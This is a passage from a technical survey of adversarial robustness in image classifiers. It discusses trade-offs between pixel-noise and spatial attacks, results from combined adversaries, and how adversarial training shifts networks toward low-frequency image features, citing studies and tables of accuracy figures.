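Tramèr and Boneh calculated how much the small term matters for d of at least 200, α = 2 and N = 49. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ has an error rate below 8% against the ℓ∞ adversary, and one that uses the sum of the weak coordinates outside the 49 positions has an error rate below 5% against the spatial adversary. But by their numerical estimate, no classifier has an average risk below about 42.5% against the two adversaries.

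A feature could still be robust under both threat models, but it would be of little use. For a feature with only the values +1 and −1, an average risk of 42.5% means an average worst-case correlation of 0.15 with the label.

The hiding step works only if the strong coordinate looks like an ordinary weak one. A white stroke among black pixels stands out, so the search over windows succeeds. How far the theorem applies to photographs depends on whether their useful patterns can blend into their surroundings when they move, which Tramèr and Boneh didn't measure.

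### What spatial attacks do to trained networks

Engstrom and colleagues attacked ordinary networks by trying every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each test image. They counted an image as misclassified if the network got any of the 775 versions wrong. The table also shows the accuracy when they applied one random transformation from the same range. They trained the "augmented" networks on randomly transformed images and the "worst-of-10" networks on the most harmful of ten random transformations of each image, which is a rough form of adversarial training.

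| Dataset | Training | Unmodified images | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
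| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against spatial attacks. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about three points, and on MNIST the ℓ∞-trained network did far worse than the standard one. Many of the features a network learns from ℓ∞ training must therefore be non-robust under spatial perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh likewise found that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept 91.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 0.2% when the adversary could choose between ℓ∞ noise and a spatial change. Training against spatial attacks alone gave 94.6% accuracy under spatial attacks and 0% under ℓ∞ attacks.

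The drop in accuracy is not caused by parts of the picture leaving the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image visible, a standard CIFAR-10 network still had only 6.6% accuracy. However, networks trained with black in the empty corners lost a good deal of accuracy when the test filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture, and vice versa. A spatial threat model thus includes a choice of how to fill the corners, as well as the angle and the shift.

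The network's design probably matters too. Tramèr and Boneh's standard MNIST network had 0% accuracy under spatial attacks, while the one Engstrom and colleagues used had 26.0%. Engstrom's network averages its last layer of features over all positions in the image, so its output depends less on where a stroke is.

Gradient attacks make features look more robust to spatial changes than they are. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 62.7% after a 200-step gradient search over the angle and shifts, 20.1% after ten random guesses, and 2.8% after a full grid search. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shifts vary, so a gradient search often stops at a local maximum. Gradient masking on MNIST leads to the same mistake for a different reason. Because these spatial changes have only three parameters, a researcher can search the grid, which is impossible for an ℓp ball.

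Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against both threat models at once, with the same strategies they used for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. On MNIST, the best network had a union accuracy of 83.8%, compared with the 91.4% that would have been possible without a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the best network had 65.7%, compared with 71.0%. The CIFAR-10 shortfall of 5.3 points is close to the 5.1 points they found for ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

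Some of this shortfall comes from training. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the black corners of a rotated CIFAR-10 image show that it was rotated. A simple program could send images with black corners to the spatially trained network and the rest to the ℓ∞-trained one, which would match the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks. Their jointly trained networks did not learn to do this, which Tramèr and Boneh take as a hint of a limitation in adversarial training.

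### Does the trade-off grow with the radius?

If ℓ∞ training moves a network towards features that depend on position, training with larger perturbations should reduce its spatial robustness more. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found this in *Can we have it all?*, where networks' spatial robustness fell progressively as they were adversarially trained with larger pixel-wise perturbations. The paper also proves a trade-off in a simple statistical setting. The proof uses a cyclic code, a set of strings that contains every circular shift of each of its strings, and pixel-wise perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of at most 4/√d. Theorem 2 has the same ℓ∞ radius when α = 2, so both proofs concern perturbations that become tiny as the number of pixels grows.

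Kamath and colleagues discuss random translations and rotations, which are a gentler test than a search for the worst one, so the worst-case conflict could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. Under random translations and rotations, the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above lose at most about a third of their accuracy, and the standard and ℓ∞-trained networks differ by less than three points. Kamath and colleagues also found that gradually increasing the difficulty of both kinds of perturbation during training improved both kinds of robustness at once, so the networks they started from were not yet at the limit set by the trade-off.

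Spatial robustness can also come from a network's architecture. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input rotates the internal features in the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues that building in rotation and scale symmetry improves adversarial robustness even without adversarial training.

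This is compatible with Singla and colleagues' finding that a built-in symmetry can reduce robustness, because invariance and equivariance are different properties. An invariant linear feature discards all information about position, leaving only the average brightness. An equivariant layer preserves position in a predictable form, so later layers can still detect a pattern wherever it occurs, much as the search over windows does. Whether symmetry helps under an ℓp threat model therefore depends on how much information the network discards to achieve it.

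### Mixing two kinds of perturbation

So far the adversary has had to choose between ℓ∞ noise and a spatial change. Tramèr and Boneh also let the adversary mix the two by splitting the budget, as they did with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise, and call this an affine adversary. For example, with a third of the spatial budget, the adversary could rotate an image by up to 10 degrees and shift it by up to one pixel, then add ℓ∞ noise with two-thirds of the usual radius.

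For a linear classifier, mixing perturbations from two ℓp balls can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone, as the convex-hull result already showed. This is because the mixture changes the classifier's score by a weighted average of the two separate effects (Claim 3 in their paper).

This argument fails for spatial changes, because scaling down the budget does not necessarily scale down the harm. In the model of Theorem 2, the spatial budget is the number of positions that x₀ can reach. If the most harmful exchange is with the nearest position, the adversary needs a spatial budget of only 2 to make it and still has nearly all of the ℓ∞ budget left.

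Theorem 4 proves this for linear classifiers that give every coordinate positive weight and x₀ more weight than any weak coordinate. Define one unit as the largest drop in score that the full ℓ∞ attack can cause. Tramèr and Boneh construct an input with label +1 and a score of 1.1 units, on which the worst exchange also lowers the score by exactly one unit. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1, so the classifier is still right. The affine adversary uses 2/N of the spatial budget to make the exchange and the remaining 1 − 2/N of the ℓ∞ budget to add noise. The score becomes 1.1 − 1 − (1 − 2/N), which is about −0.86 for N = 49, so the classifier is wrong.

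The theorem shows that such inputs exist, so the affine adversary always causes more errors than one who must choose, but it doesn't show how many more. Tramèr and Boneh measured that on their jointly trained networks:

| Dataset | Threat models | Adversary chooses one | Adversary mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and spatial | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and spatial | 65.7% | 56.0% |
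| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two perturbations lowers accuracy by 21.2 points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10 when one of them is spatial, but by only 3.1 when both are ℓp noise.

Rowe and colleagues object that dividing the budget makes the adversary too weak. A rotated image with faint noise looks the same to a person as a rotated image without it, so they see no reason to reduce the noise because the image has been rotated. Their adversary applies a full spatial change and then adds ℓ∞ noise up to the full radius. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several versions of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's answers on the original and the perturbed image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), the accuracies were:

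| Training | ℓ∞ | Spatial | Adversary chooses one | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Spatial only | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Full combination | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Alternating all three | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The network that trained on the worse of the two attacks resists each one nearly as well as a network trained on that attack alone, and it classifies half of the images correctly whichever attack the adversary chooses. When the adversary applies both attacks to the same image, it classifies only 14.3% correctly. Good results against each attack separately therefore do not show how well a network will resist the two combined.

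The true figures for the combination may be lower still. The attack first finds the most harmful spatial change and adds noise only to that version, but the noise might do more damage after a different rotation. Training is also far from optimal, since the network trained only on combinations did worse against them than the one that alternated between the three kinds of attack.

Rowe and colleagues also proved that no linear classifier beats guessing against the full combination on data like Tramèr and Boneh's. Their proof assumes the spatial adversary can reach an eighth of all positions, or 128 on a 32-by-32 grid, while shifts of up to three pixels reach 49. It doesn't cover non-linear classifiers, which could still improve on the low accuracies in the table.

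By the subset rule, the same ordering applies to single features. A feature that is robust when the adversary can combine ℓ∞ noise with a rotation is also robust when the adversary must choose one of them, but the converse does not always hold.

### Perturbations that the training did not anticipate

Attackers can also change images in many ways that aren't spatial. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue that real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small ℓp noise or to keep using the same attack. They built ImageNet-UA to test ImageNet networks against attacks that the networks had not met in training, and designed four new attacks for it. Existing defences provided little robustness to these attacks, and measuring ℓ∞ robustness alone gave a narrow picture of how robust a network was.

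ℓp training can still give a little robustness to other kinds of change. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, it helped against most of the other changes they tried, from snow and wood grain to elastic warps. Some features are evidently robust to both ℓp noise and several other changes, although the benefit does not extend to rotations.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* uses "unforeseen" more narrowly, for an adversary whose threat model contains the one used in training and more. For an ℓ∞-trained network, an adversary who can only rotate images is not unforeseen, because rotations don't include ℓ∞ noise, but one who can also add the noise is. An unforeseen adversary in this sense can lower a feature's worst-case correlation but not raise it, while an adversary with an entirely different set of changes can do either.

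In 2019, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks raised a more general objection to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. They argued that its claim about non-robust features was a special case of what researchers on distribution shift (differences between the training data and the data a model is used on) already accepted, that models learn superficial correlations and fail when those correlations no longer hold. In their view, an adversarial perturbation is the worst case of such a shift, and small gradient-based perturbations are only a small part of the problem. They also noted that adversarial training can make a network less accurate under ordinary changes such as fog, and concluded that adversarially trained networks are biased towards different superficial patterns and are not robust in any general sense. They called for harder and more varied tests instead of a fixation on one kind of perturbation.

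Ilyas and colleagues agreed that a wider set of perturbations was needed. They expected it to expose more non-robust features and narrow down the useful features that people want models to rely on. The first expectation follows from the subset rule, but the second depends on which perturbations researchers add. For instance, an adversary allowed to rotate images by 180 degrees could make a 6 look like a 9, and the features people use to tell the two digits apart would count as non-robust.

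## Which image frequencies adversarial training makes robust

Gilmer, who raised the problem of fog with Hendrycks, also co-wrote a study that traced it to the frequencies that make up an image. For some datasets under the usual norms, robust features are roughly the coarse, low-frequency patterns, and non-robust features are the fine, high-frequency ones. The study encouraged this summary of adversarial training, but the summary can fail when the threat model or the data change.

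### Images as sums of waves

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a grid of 1,024 numbers. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves that each cover the whole image. The value of the pixel in row m and column n becomes the sum, over all pairs (u, v), of

A(u, v) · cos( 2π(u·m + v·n)/32 + φ(u, v) ).

Here u and v are the numbers of cycles a wave completes down and across the image, A is the wave's strength, and φ sets where its bright stripes fall. The wave with u = v = 0 is constant and carries the average brightness. The wave with u = 0 and v = 1 has one bright and one dark band across the width. With v = 16, the wave switches between bright and dark at every pixel, which is the finest pattern the grid can hold.

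Waves with few cycles are low-frequency and waves with many cycles are high-frequency. An image rebuilt from its lowest frequencies alone looks like a blurred arrangement of coloured patches, and one rebuilt from its highest frequencies shows only faint edges and fine texture. The full set of waves loses nothing: as *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) sets out, an inverse transform recovers the original image. (Some of the studies below use the discrete cosine transform, a close relative in which the positions of the waves are fixed.)

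Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of its signal is at low frequencies.

### Adding one wave at a time

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) first trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered images to see how much a network can learn from each end of the frequency spectrum. With a severe low-pass filter, which keeps only the lowest frequencies, a network still reached over 30% accuracy on images that looked like blobs of colour. With a severe high-pass filter, which keeps only the highest, accuracy was about 50%, although the remaining patterns were nearly invisible to people. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

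A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to. Making one involves adding a single wave of fixed ℓ2 size to the test images, with a sign chosen at random for each colour channel, and recording the network's error rate. Repeating this for every wave produces a grid of error rates, drawn with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

On CIFAR-10 the waves had an ℓ2 size of 4. In a single colour channel, such a wave moves pixel values by up to about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. The heat map shows the response to these large waves with random signs, rather than to perturbations chosen to do the most harm.

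The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. Training on images with added Gaussian noise, which is random and equally strong at all frequencies, had the same effect. Yin and colleagues also tested the networks on images with added random noise of a fixed size that contained only the lowest few frequencies. The normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

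"Robust at high frequencies" here means that high-frequency perturbations do the network little harm. This is usually because the network has stopped relying on high-frequency features, since they are non-robust. The robust features it keeps are mostly at low frequencies, where perturbations can still hurt it.

Yin and colleagues connected this to CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Random noise has far more high-frequency content than photographs, and blurring mostly changes high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. The "low-pass" network filters high frequencies out of its input, and AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations used in training.

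| Test images | Normal training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% | 92.35% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% | 74.47% | 78.34% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 79.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% | 88.40% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% | 69.17% | 95.26% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% | 81.91% | 94.63% |

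Adversarial training and the low-pass filter both help against noise and blur but hurt on fog and contrast. A high-pass filter in front of an ImageNet network had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.15% to 64.59% and on contrast from 44.49% to 49.11%, but lowering it on shot noise from 42.94% to 38.37%.

The best-known figure for the loss on contrast comes from earlier work by Ford and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. In the table, the average loss on contrast is only 5.25 points, less than the 9 points the same network loses on unmodified images. The effect on contrast therefore varies a good deal between networks and levels of severity. The 17-point loss on fog is clearer evidence of a weakness at low frequencies because it is much larger than the loss on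 unmodified images.

Whether adversarial training improves overall robustness to corruptions depends on how one averages the results. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 77.28% to 80.95%. But the benchmark's standard score, which divides each corruption's error by the normal network's error on it, was 8% worse than for normal training. The normal network makes few errors on fog and brightness changes, so extra errors on them count heavily in this score.

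### Why the usual norms penalise high frequencies

A wave's coefficient is the amount of that wave in an image, with the wave scaled to an ℓ2 length of one. By Parseval's theorem, the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values, so a perturbation has the same ℓ2 length in pixels as in waves. An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can therefore change any one coefficient by up to 0.5, however coarse or fine the wave.

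Photographs vary less along fine waves than along coarse ones. Suppose that a feature measures a single wave's coefficient and that the two classes are equally common. By the dual-norm formula, the feature's ℓ2 critical radius is half the gap between the two classes' average coefficients. This half-gap can't exceed the coefficient's standard deviation over all images. The fine waves are therefore the fragile ones, just as the directions in which the data vary least are fragile in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues. For example, a fine wave with a standard deviation of 0.1 is non-robust at a radius of 0.5, even if its coefficient predicts the label perfectly.

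A feature can also combine many weak waves, as feature B combined weak coordinates. Within a band of frequencies, the largest ℓ2 critical radius a linear feature can reach is the ℓ2 length of the class half-gap in that band. A colour image of CIFAR-10 size has 3,072 coefficients, and 2,304 remain after setting aside a low-frequency square of 16 by 16 waves in each channel. If the half-gap were 0.01 in each remaining coefficient, a feature combining them all would have a critical radius of 0.01·√2304 = 0.48, just too small to be robust at a radius of 0.5. If the half-gap were 0.02, the critical radius would be 0.96 and the feature would be robust. High-frequency features are therefore at a disadvantage under ℓ2, but the norm by itself does not make them non-robust.

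A similar argument covers non-linear features, such as a measure of texture roughness. If the high-frequency part of every image has an ℓ2 length below the radius, the adversary can subtract it completely. Every feature that depends only on that part then has the same value for all images and no longer correlates with the label. This suggests that the high-pass experiment on ImageNet matters for robustness because a network can reach 50% accuracy using nearly invisible patterns, which an adversary limited to nearly invisible changes can often erase or replace.

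The ℓ∞ norm also treats waves of different frequencies almost alike. In a colour channel with n pixels, a wave of ℓ2 length one has no value larger than √(2/n) in magnitude, so its absolute values sum to at least √(n/2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they sum to at most √n. This sum, which is the dual norm for an ℓ∞ adversary, therefore varies by a factor of at most 1.41 between any two waves. For a 32-by-32 channel, it lies between 22.6 and 32. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a feature that measures a single wave in such a channel needs a half-gap of between about 0.7 and 1.0 to be robust, whatever the wave's frequency.

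The same holds for ℓ1. The wave's dual norm is then its largest absolute value, which lies between 1/√n and √(2/n). Features A and B depend on different numbers of inputs, but whole-image waves all depend on many, so switching between these three norms hardly changes the waves' order.

Small shifts make different features non-robust than ℓ2 perturbations do. A shift of up to three pixels can turn a wave with a period of up to six pixels into its exact opposite, while it moves a wave with a period of 32 pixels by less than a tenth of a cycle. Features that depend on the position of a fine wave are therefore non-robust under small shifts. But a circular shift doesn't change a wave's strength, so a feature that measures the strength of a fine texture can be robust under shifts and non-robust under ℓ2.

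The claim that robust features are low-frequency depends on pixel norms allowing about the same change at every frequency and on photographs carrying most of their signal at low frequencies. If this explanation is right, changing either the allowed perturbations or the images should change which frequencies are robust.

### Changing the perturbations

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) restricted the adversary's perturbations to chosen frequencies of the discrete cosine transform during adversarial training. For each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet), they trained 64 networks, each against perturbations at a different one of the 64 frequencies, and then attacked every network at every frequency.

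Networks did well against attacks at the frequency used in their training, including the low ones. Training against low-frequency perturbations therefore gives robustness at low frequencies, which ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 tends to reduce. Networks trained at middle and high frequencies also withstood a fairly wide range of other frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies had a narrower range. (Under ℓ∞, the bands are not sharp. Each attack step keeps only the sign of the change at each pixel, which spreads some low-frequency content into high frequencies.)

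They also varied how much of the perturbation was low-frequency. Each attack step was

δ = λ·α·sign(g_low) + (1 − λ)·α·sign(g_high),

where g_low and g_high are the low- and high-frequency parts of the loss gradient, α is the step size, and λ sets the weight of the low part. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, raising λ increased robustness to standard attacks and lowered accuracy on unmodified images. On ImageNet, robustness then fell sharply at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to the middle frequencies, which matter on ImageNet and which the adversary neglects when λ is that high. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because high frequencies matter more there. The adversary's spectrum thus affects which features survive training and how much accuracy the network gives up.

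A threat model can also bound the perturbation in the Fourier domain instead of in pixels, as the doctoral thesis *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) does. Its Fourier-ℓ∞ adversary may change every coefficient by up to the same amount. Pooling doesn't help against this adversary, just as it didn't help feature B against an ordinary ℓ∞ adversary. In the example of 2,304 waves with a half-gap of 0.01, the critical radius is 0.01 no matter how many waves the feature combines. In the thesis, high-frequency attacks of this kind succeeded with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones, as one would expect if high-frequency signals are weaker.

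How an attacker searches for a perturbation can also change the perturbation's frequency spectrum. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's code in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into shorter lists of numbers and reconstructs them. The resulting perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency, while those from two attacks that change pixels directly were spread more widely. A network that depends on low-frequency features could look more robust against the pixel attacks than against this one.

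### Changing the images

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) kept the ℓ2 norm and changed the images, swapping the low and high frequencies of every image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The flipped images look like noise to a person, but they contain the same information, and networks can still learn from them. A ResNet-50 reached 68.12% accuracy on flipped ImageNet, compared with 76.15% on the original.

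They then measured each network's margin in different frequency bands. The margin in a band is the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation within that band that changes the network's answer. On the original MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On the flipped versions, this order reversed, though not exactly. The networks therefore depend on whichever band contains the useful signal, and their preference for low frequencies does not come from their design alone.

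The reversal also appeared after adversarial training. The attack kept the same ℓ2 radius, since flipping does not change a perturbation's ℓ2 length, and was adjusted so that flipping an attacked image back always gave valid pixel values. On flipped CIFAR-10, the perturbations stayed at high frequencies throughout training, and the margins reversed along with the data. The same norm and radius therefore gave opposite robustness results for low and high frequencies.

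However, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 had 54.86% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 but only 42.32% on the flipped version. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune the training for flipped images, which may explain part of the drop. Convolutional networks also combine neighbouring pixels, which probably suits ordinary images better because their neighbouring pixels are similar.

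### Where the frequency account fails

Training on noise with the same frequency spectrum as fog can make a network less accurate on foggy images, which suggests that frequency is not all that matters for robustness. Yin and colleagues generated random noise whose average size at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption, and added it to the CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96.06% to 90.90% at the mildest level and from 74.29% to 46.26% at the most severe.

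Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs contain so much of their information at low frequencies. Their noise also reproduced only the average amplitude of each frequency in fog, not the way the waves line up to form it, so a network could learn to withstand the noise without learning to withstand fog. Two perturbation sets with the same spectrum can therefore make different features non-robust.

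Maiya and colleagues read this result as a claim that training with low-frequency perturbations does not help against those frequencies, and they dispute it with their own experiments. But Yin and colleagues reported that the network trained on fog noise did become more robust to single low-frequency waves, though it failed on fog itself. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that robustness carries over more readily to perturbations made in the same way than to those that only share the same frequencies.

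The frequencies in adversarial perturbations depend on how the network was trained. Yin and colleagues attacked networks with projected gradient descent and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations had much more high-frequency content than photographs do and were spread fairly evenly over the spectrum. For an adversarially trained network, they were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum like that of photographs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, also found mostly low-frequency perturbations for an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. An attack follows the gradient of the network it targets, so its spectrum shows which frequencies that network still depends on.

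Filtering out some image frequencies is a weak defence because an attacker who knows about the filter can search the remaining frequencies, where normal networks are also fragile. One such filter is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and which several researchers had proposed as a way to remove adversarial perturbations. Yin and colleagues found that adding a single well-chosen wave of ℓ2 size 24 reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network to below 10%, while people could still recognise the images.

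Later work found that attacks adapt in the same way in other settings. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that attacks with full access to a network adapt to the frequency band where it is most sensitive. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both low- and high-frequency perturbations greatly reduced robust accuracy, while on Tiny ImageNet the low-frequency ones did much more damage. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255 on 400 samples. Attacks limited to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and those limited to high frequencies were also highly effective.

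### Differences between datasets

Much of the early evidence that adversarial training causes a shift from high to low frequencies was based on CIFAR-10, whose images are very small. Maiya and colleagues compared it with ImageNet and TinyImageNet by measuring how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affects a network's output. On CIFAR-10, the influential frequencies were high for a normal network and moved lower after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, they were already in the low-to-middle range, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The pattern held for another network design, for ℓ2 attacks and for scaled-down images, so image size alone does not explain it.

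Training with missing frequencies showed a similar difference. When Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. High-frequency features are evidently more useful on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training has more of them to remove there.

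The more recent *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports mostly similar results. It finds that a normally trained ImageNet classifier depends less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but more on middle frequencies than either an adversarially trained classifier or one built on an image generator's internal representations. The effect of adversarial training on ImageNet may therefore be better described as a shift away from middle frequencies.

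Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose more generally that a network places its decision boundary close to the data only along directions that help it tell the classes apart. They first tested this on artificial inputs of 100 numbers, where a single direction separated the two classes and the rest was noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 within a small set of noise directions.

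When a network was trained normally on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, its margins at high frequencies became very large. It still reached 89.67% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 93.03% for a network trained on the full images. A network can thus become insensitive to high-frequency perturbations without adversarial training, if those frequencies don't help it classify its training data. The network trained on full images did depend on high frequencies, and it scored only 27.45% on test images without them.

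Adversarial training also makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies, but how it does so is less obvious. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations made during adversarial training had almost all their energy at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. On ImageNet, a normal network's margin at high frequencies was already much larger than the perturbations used in training, and it still grew more than the margin at low frequencies. These results would be unexpected if the adversary simply erased weak high-frequency signals.

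The proposed explanation is that training is sensitive to small movements of the data. In another artificial dataset, one direction separated the classes by a small gap, and a second direction contained a wide pattern in which the classes alternated. When the feature in the first direction was smaller than 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it used the first direction and ignored the pattern. A small movement of the training points in one direction therefore removed a decision boundary in another. Adversarial training may work the same way, with low-frequency perturbations causing the network to drop its high-frequency features.

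However, comparing margins with perturbations on ImageNet gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because the high-frequency margin is for perturbations made of only 64 of more than 50,000 waves. An adversary who combines many such groups can do the same harm with a smaller total change, as the pooling arithmetic implies, so erasure and sensitivity may both contribute. Either way, the features that adversarial training removes need not be at the same frequencies as the training perturbations.

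### Attempts to correct the low-frequency bias

Some results suggest that adversarial training removes features that would have been robust, as well as high-frequency features that the threat model makes non-robust. If it removed only the non-robust ones, no correction could recover them without losing robustness.

In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024), Zhang, Weng and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on images with only part of their frequency spectrum. Accuracy levelled off quickly as higher frequencies were added, so the networks were making little use of them. The researchers then inserted a small module after the network's first layer that splits the layer's output into low- and high-frequency parts, passes the high part through three extra convolutional layers, and adds the two parts back together. A training penalty keeps the network's emphasis on the high part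 close to a set level.

On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the module raised a wide residual network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 51.69% to 53.76%. Accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly, from 85.17% to 85.89%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 27.86% to 30.27%. The norm and radius were the same with and without the module, so some of the low-frequency bias probably comes from training and not from the threat model. But the gains are small, and the module adds layers as well as changing the emphasis. On a smaller network, the module alone raised robust accuracy from 47.10% to 47.83%, and the penalty added another half a percentage point.

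Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, assumed the opposite, that adversarial vulnerability is a high-frequency phenomenon. They added a pooling layer based on the Haar wavelet, which separates a signal into local averages and local differences, and argued that this layer makes the network's output change more smoothly with its input. They report considerable robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and low error at high frequencies in the Fourier heat map. Both approaches reportedly succeeded, so it is hard to attribute either gain to a particular frequency band.

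Gains in measured robustness from filtering images can mislead. Huang and colleagues passed images through a low-pass filter before giving them to an adversarially trained ResNet-20. Keeping only a 16-by-16 square of low frequencies lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 76.67% to 74.18%, so the network had made little use of the higher frequencies. Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 43.12% to 46.12%. Under another attack, accuracy rose from 39.78% to 61.06% when the filter removed only the outermost frequencies. This larger gain suggests that the attack did not take the filter into account. If so, an attacker who did could undo much of the gain.

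To address the weakness on fog and contrast, Yin and colleagues recommend training on more varied images. In their tests, AutoAugment improved accuracy over normal training on all but one of the 15 corruptions, even though they had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. Its average accuracy on the corruptions was 86.13%, the highest among the methods they compared. But its heat map showed that it was still less robust than the normal network at some frequencies, and the accuracy results are for corruptions, not worst-case perturbations.

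*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference for low frequencies is enough to make a network robust. The study began with networks trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex. Earlier work had found these networks to be more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The study measured how much each network depends on different frequencies from the spectrum of the perturbations that fooled it. Across these networks and several controls, robustness rose with dependence on the lowest frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and fell with dependence on a high-frequency band (−0.81). It also fell with dependence on a fairly low band, 7 to 14 cycles per image (−0.67), so the relationship does not change smoothly from low to high frequencies.

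Shao and colleagues then trained networks to prefer particular frequencies by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only those frequencies kept their structure. Networks trained to prefer low frequencies shifted much further towards them than the brain-matched networks had, but gained only modest robustness. Training networks to prefer the middle frequencies that people use to recognise objects did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. They conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main cause of the robustness. Low-frequency features can also be fragile, because the adversary's budget is just as large at low frequencies as at high ones.

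## Distances built to match perception or the task

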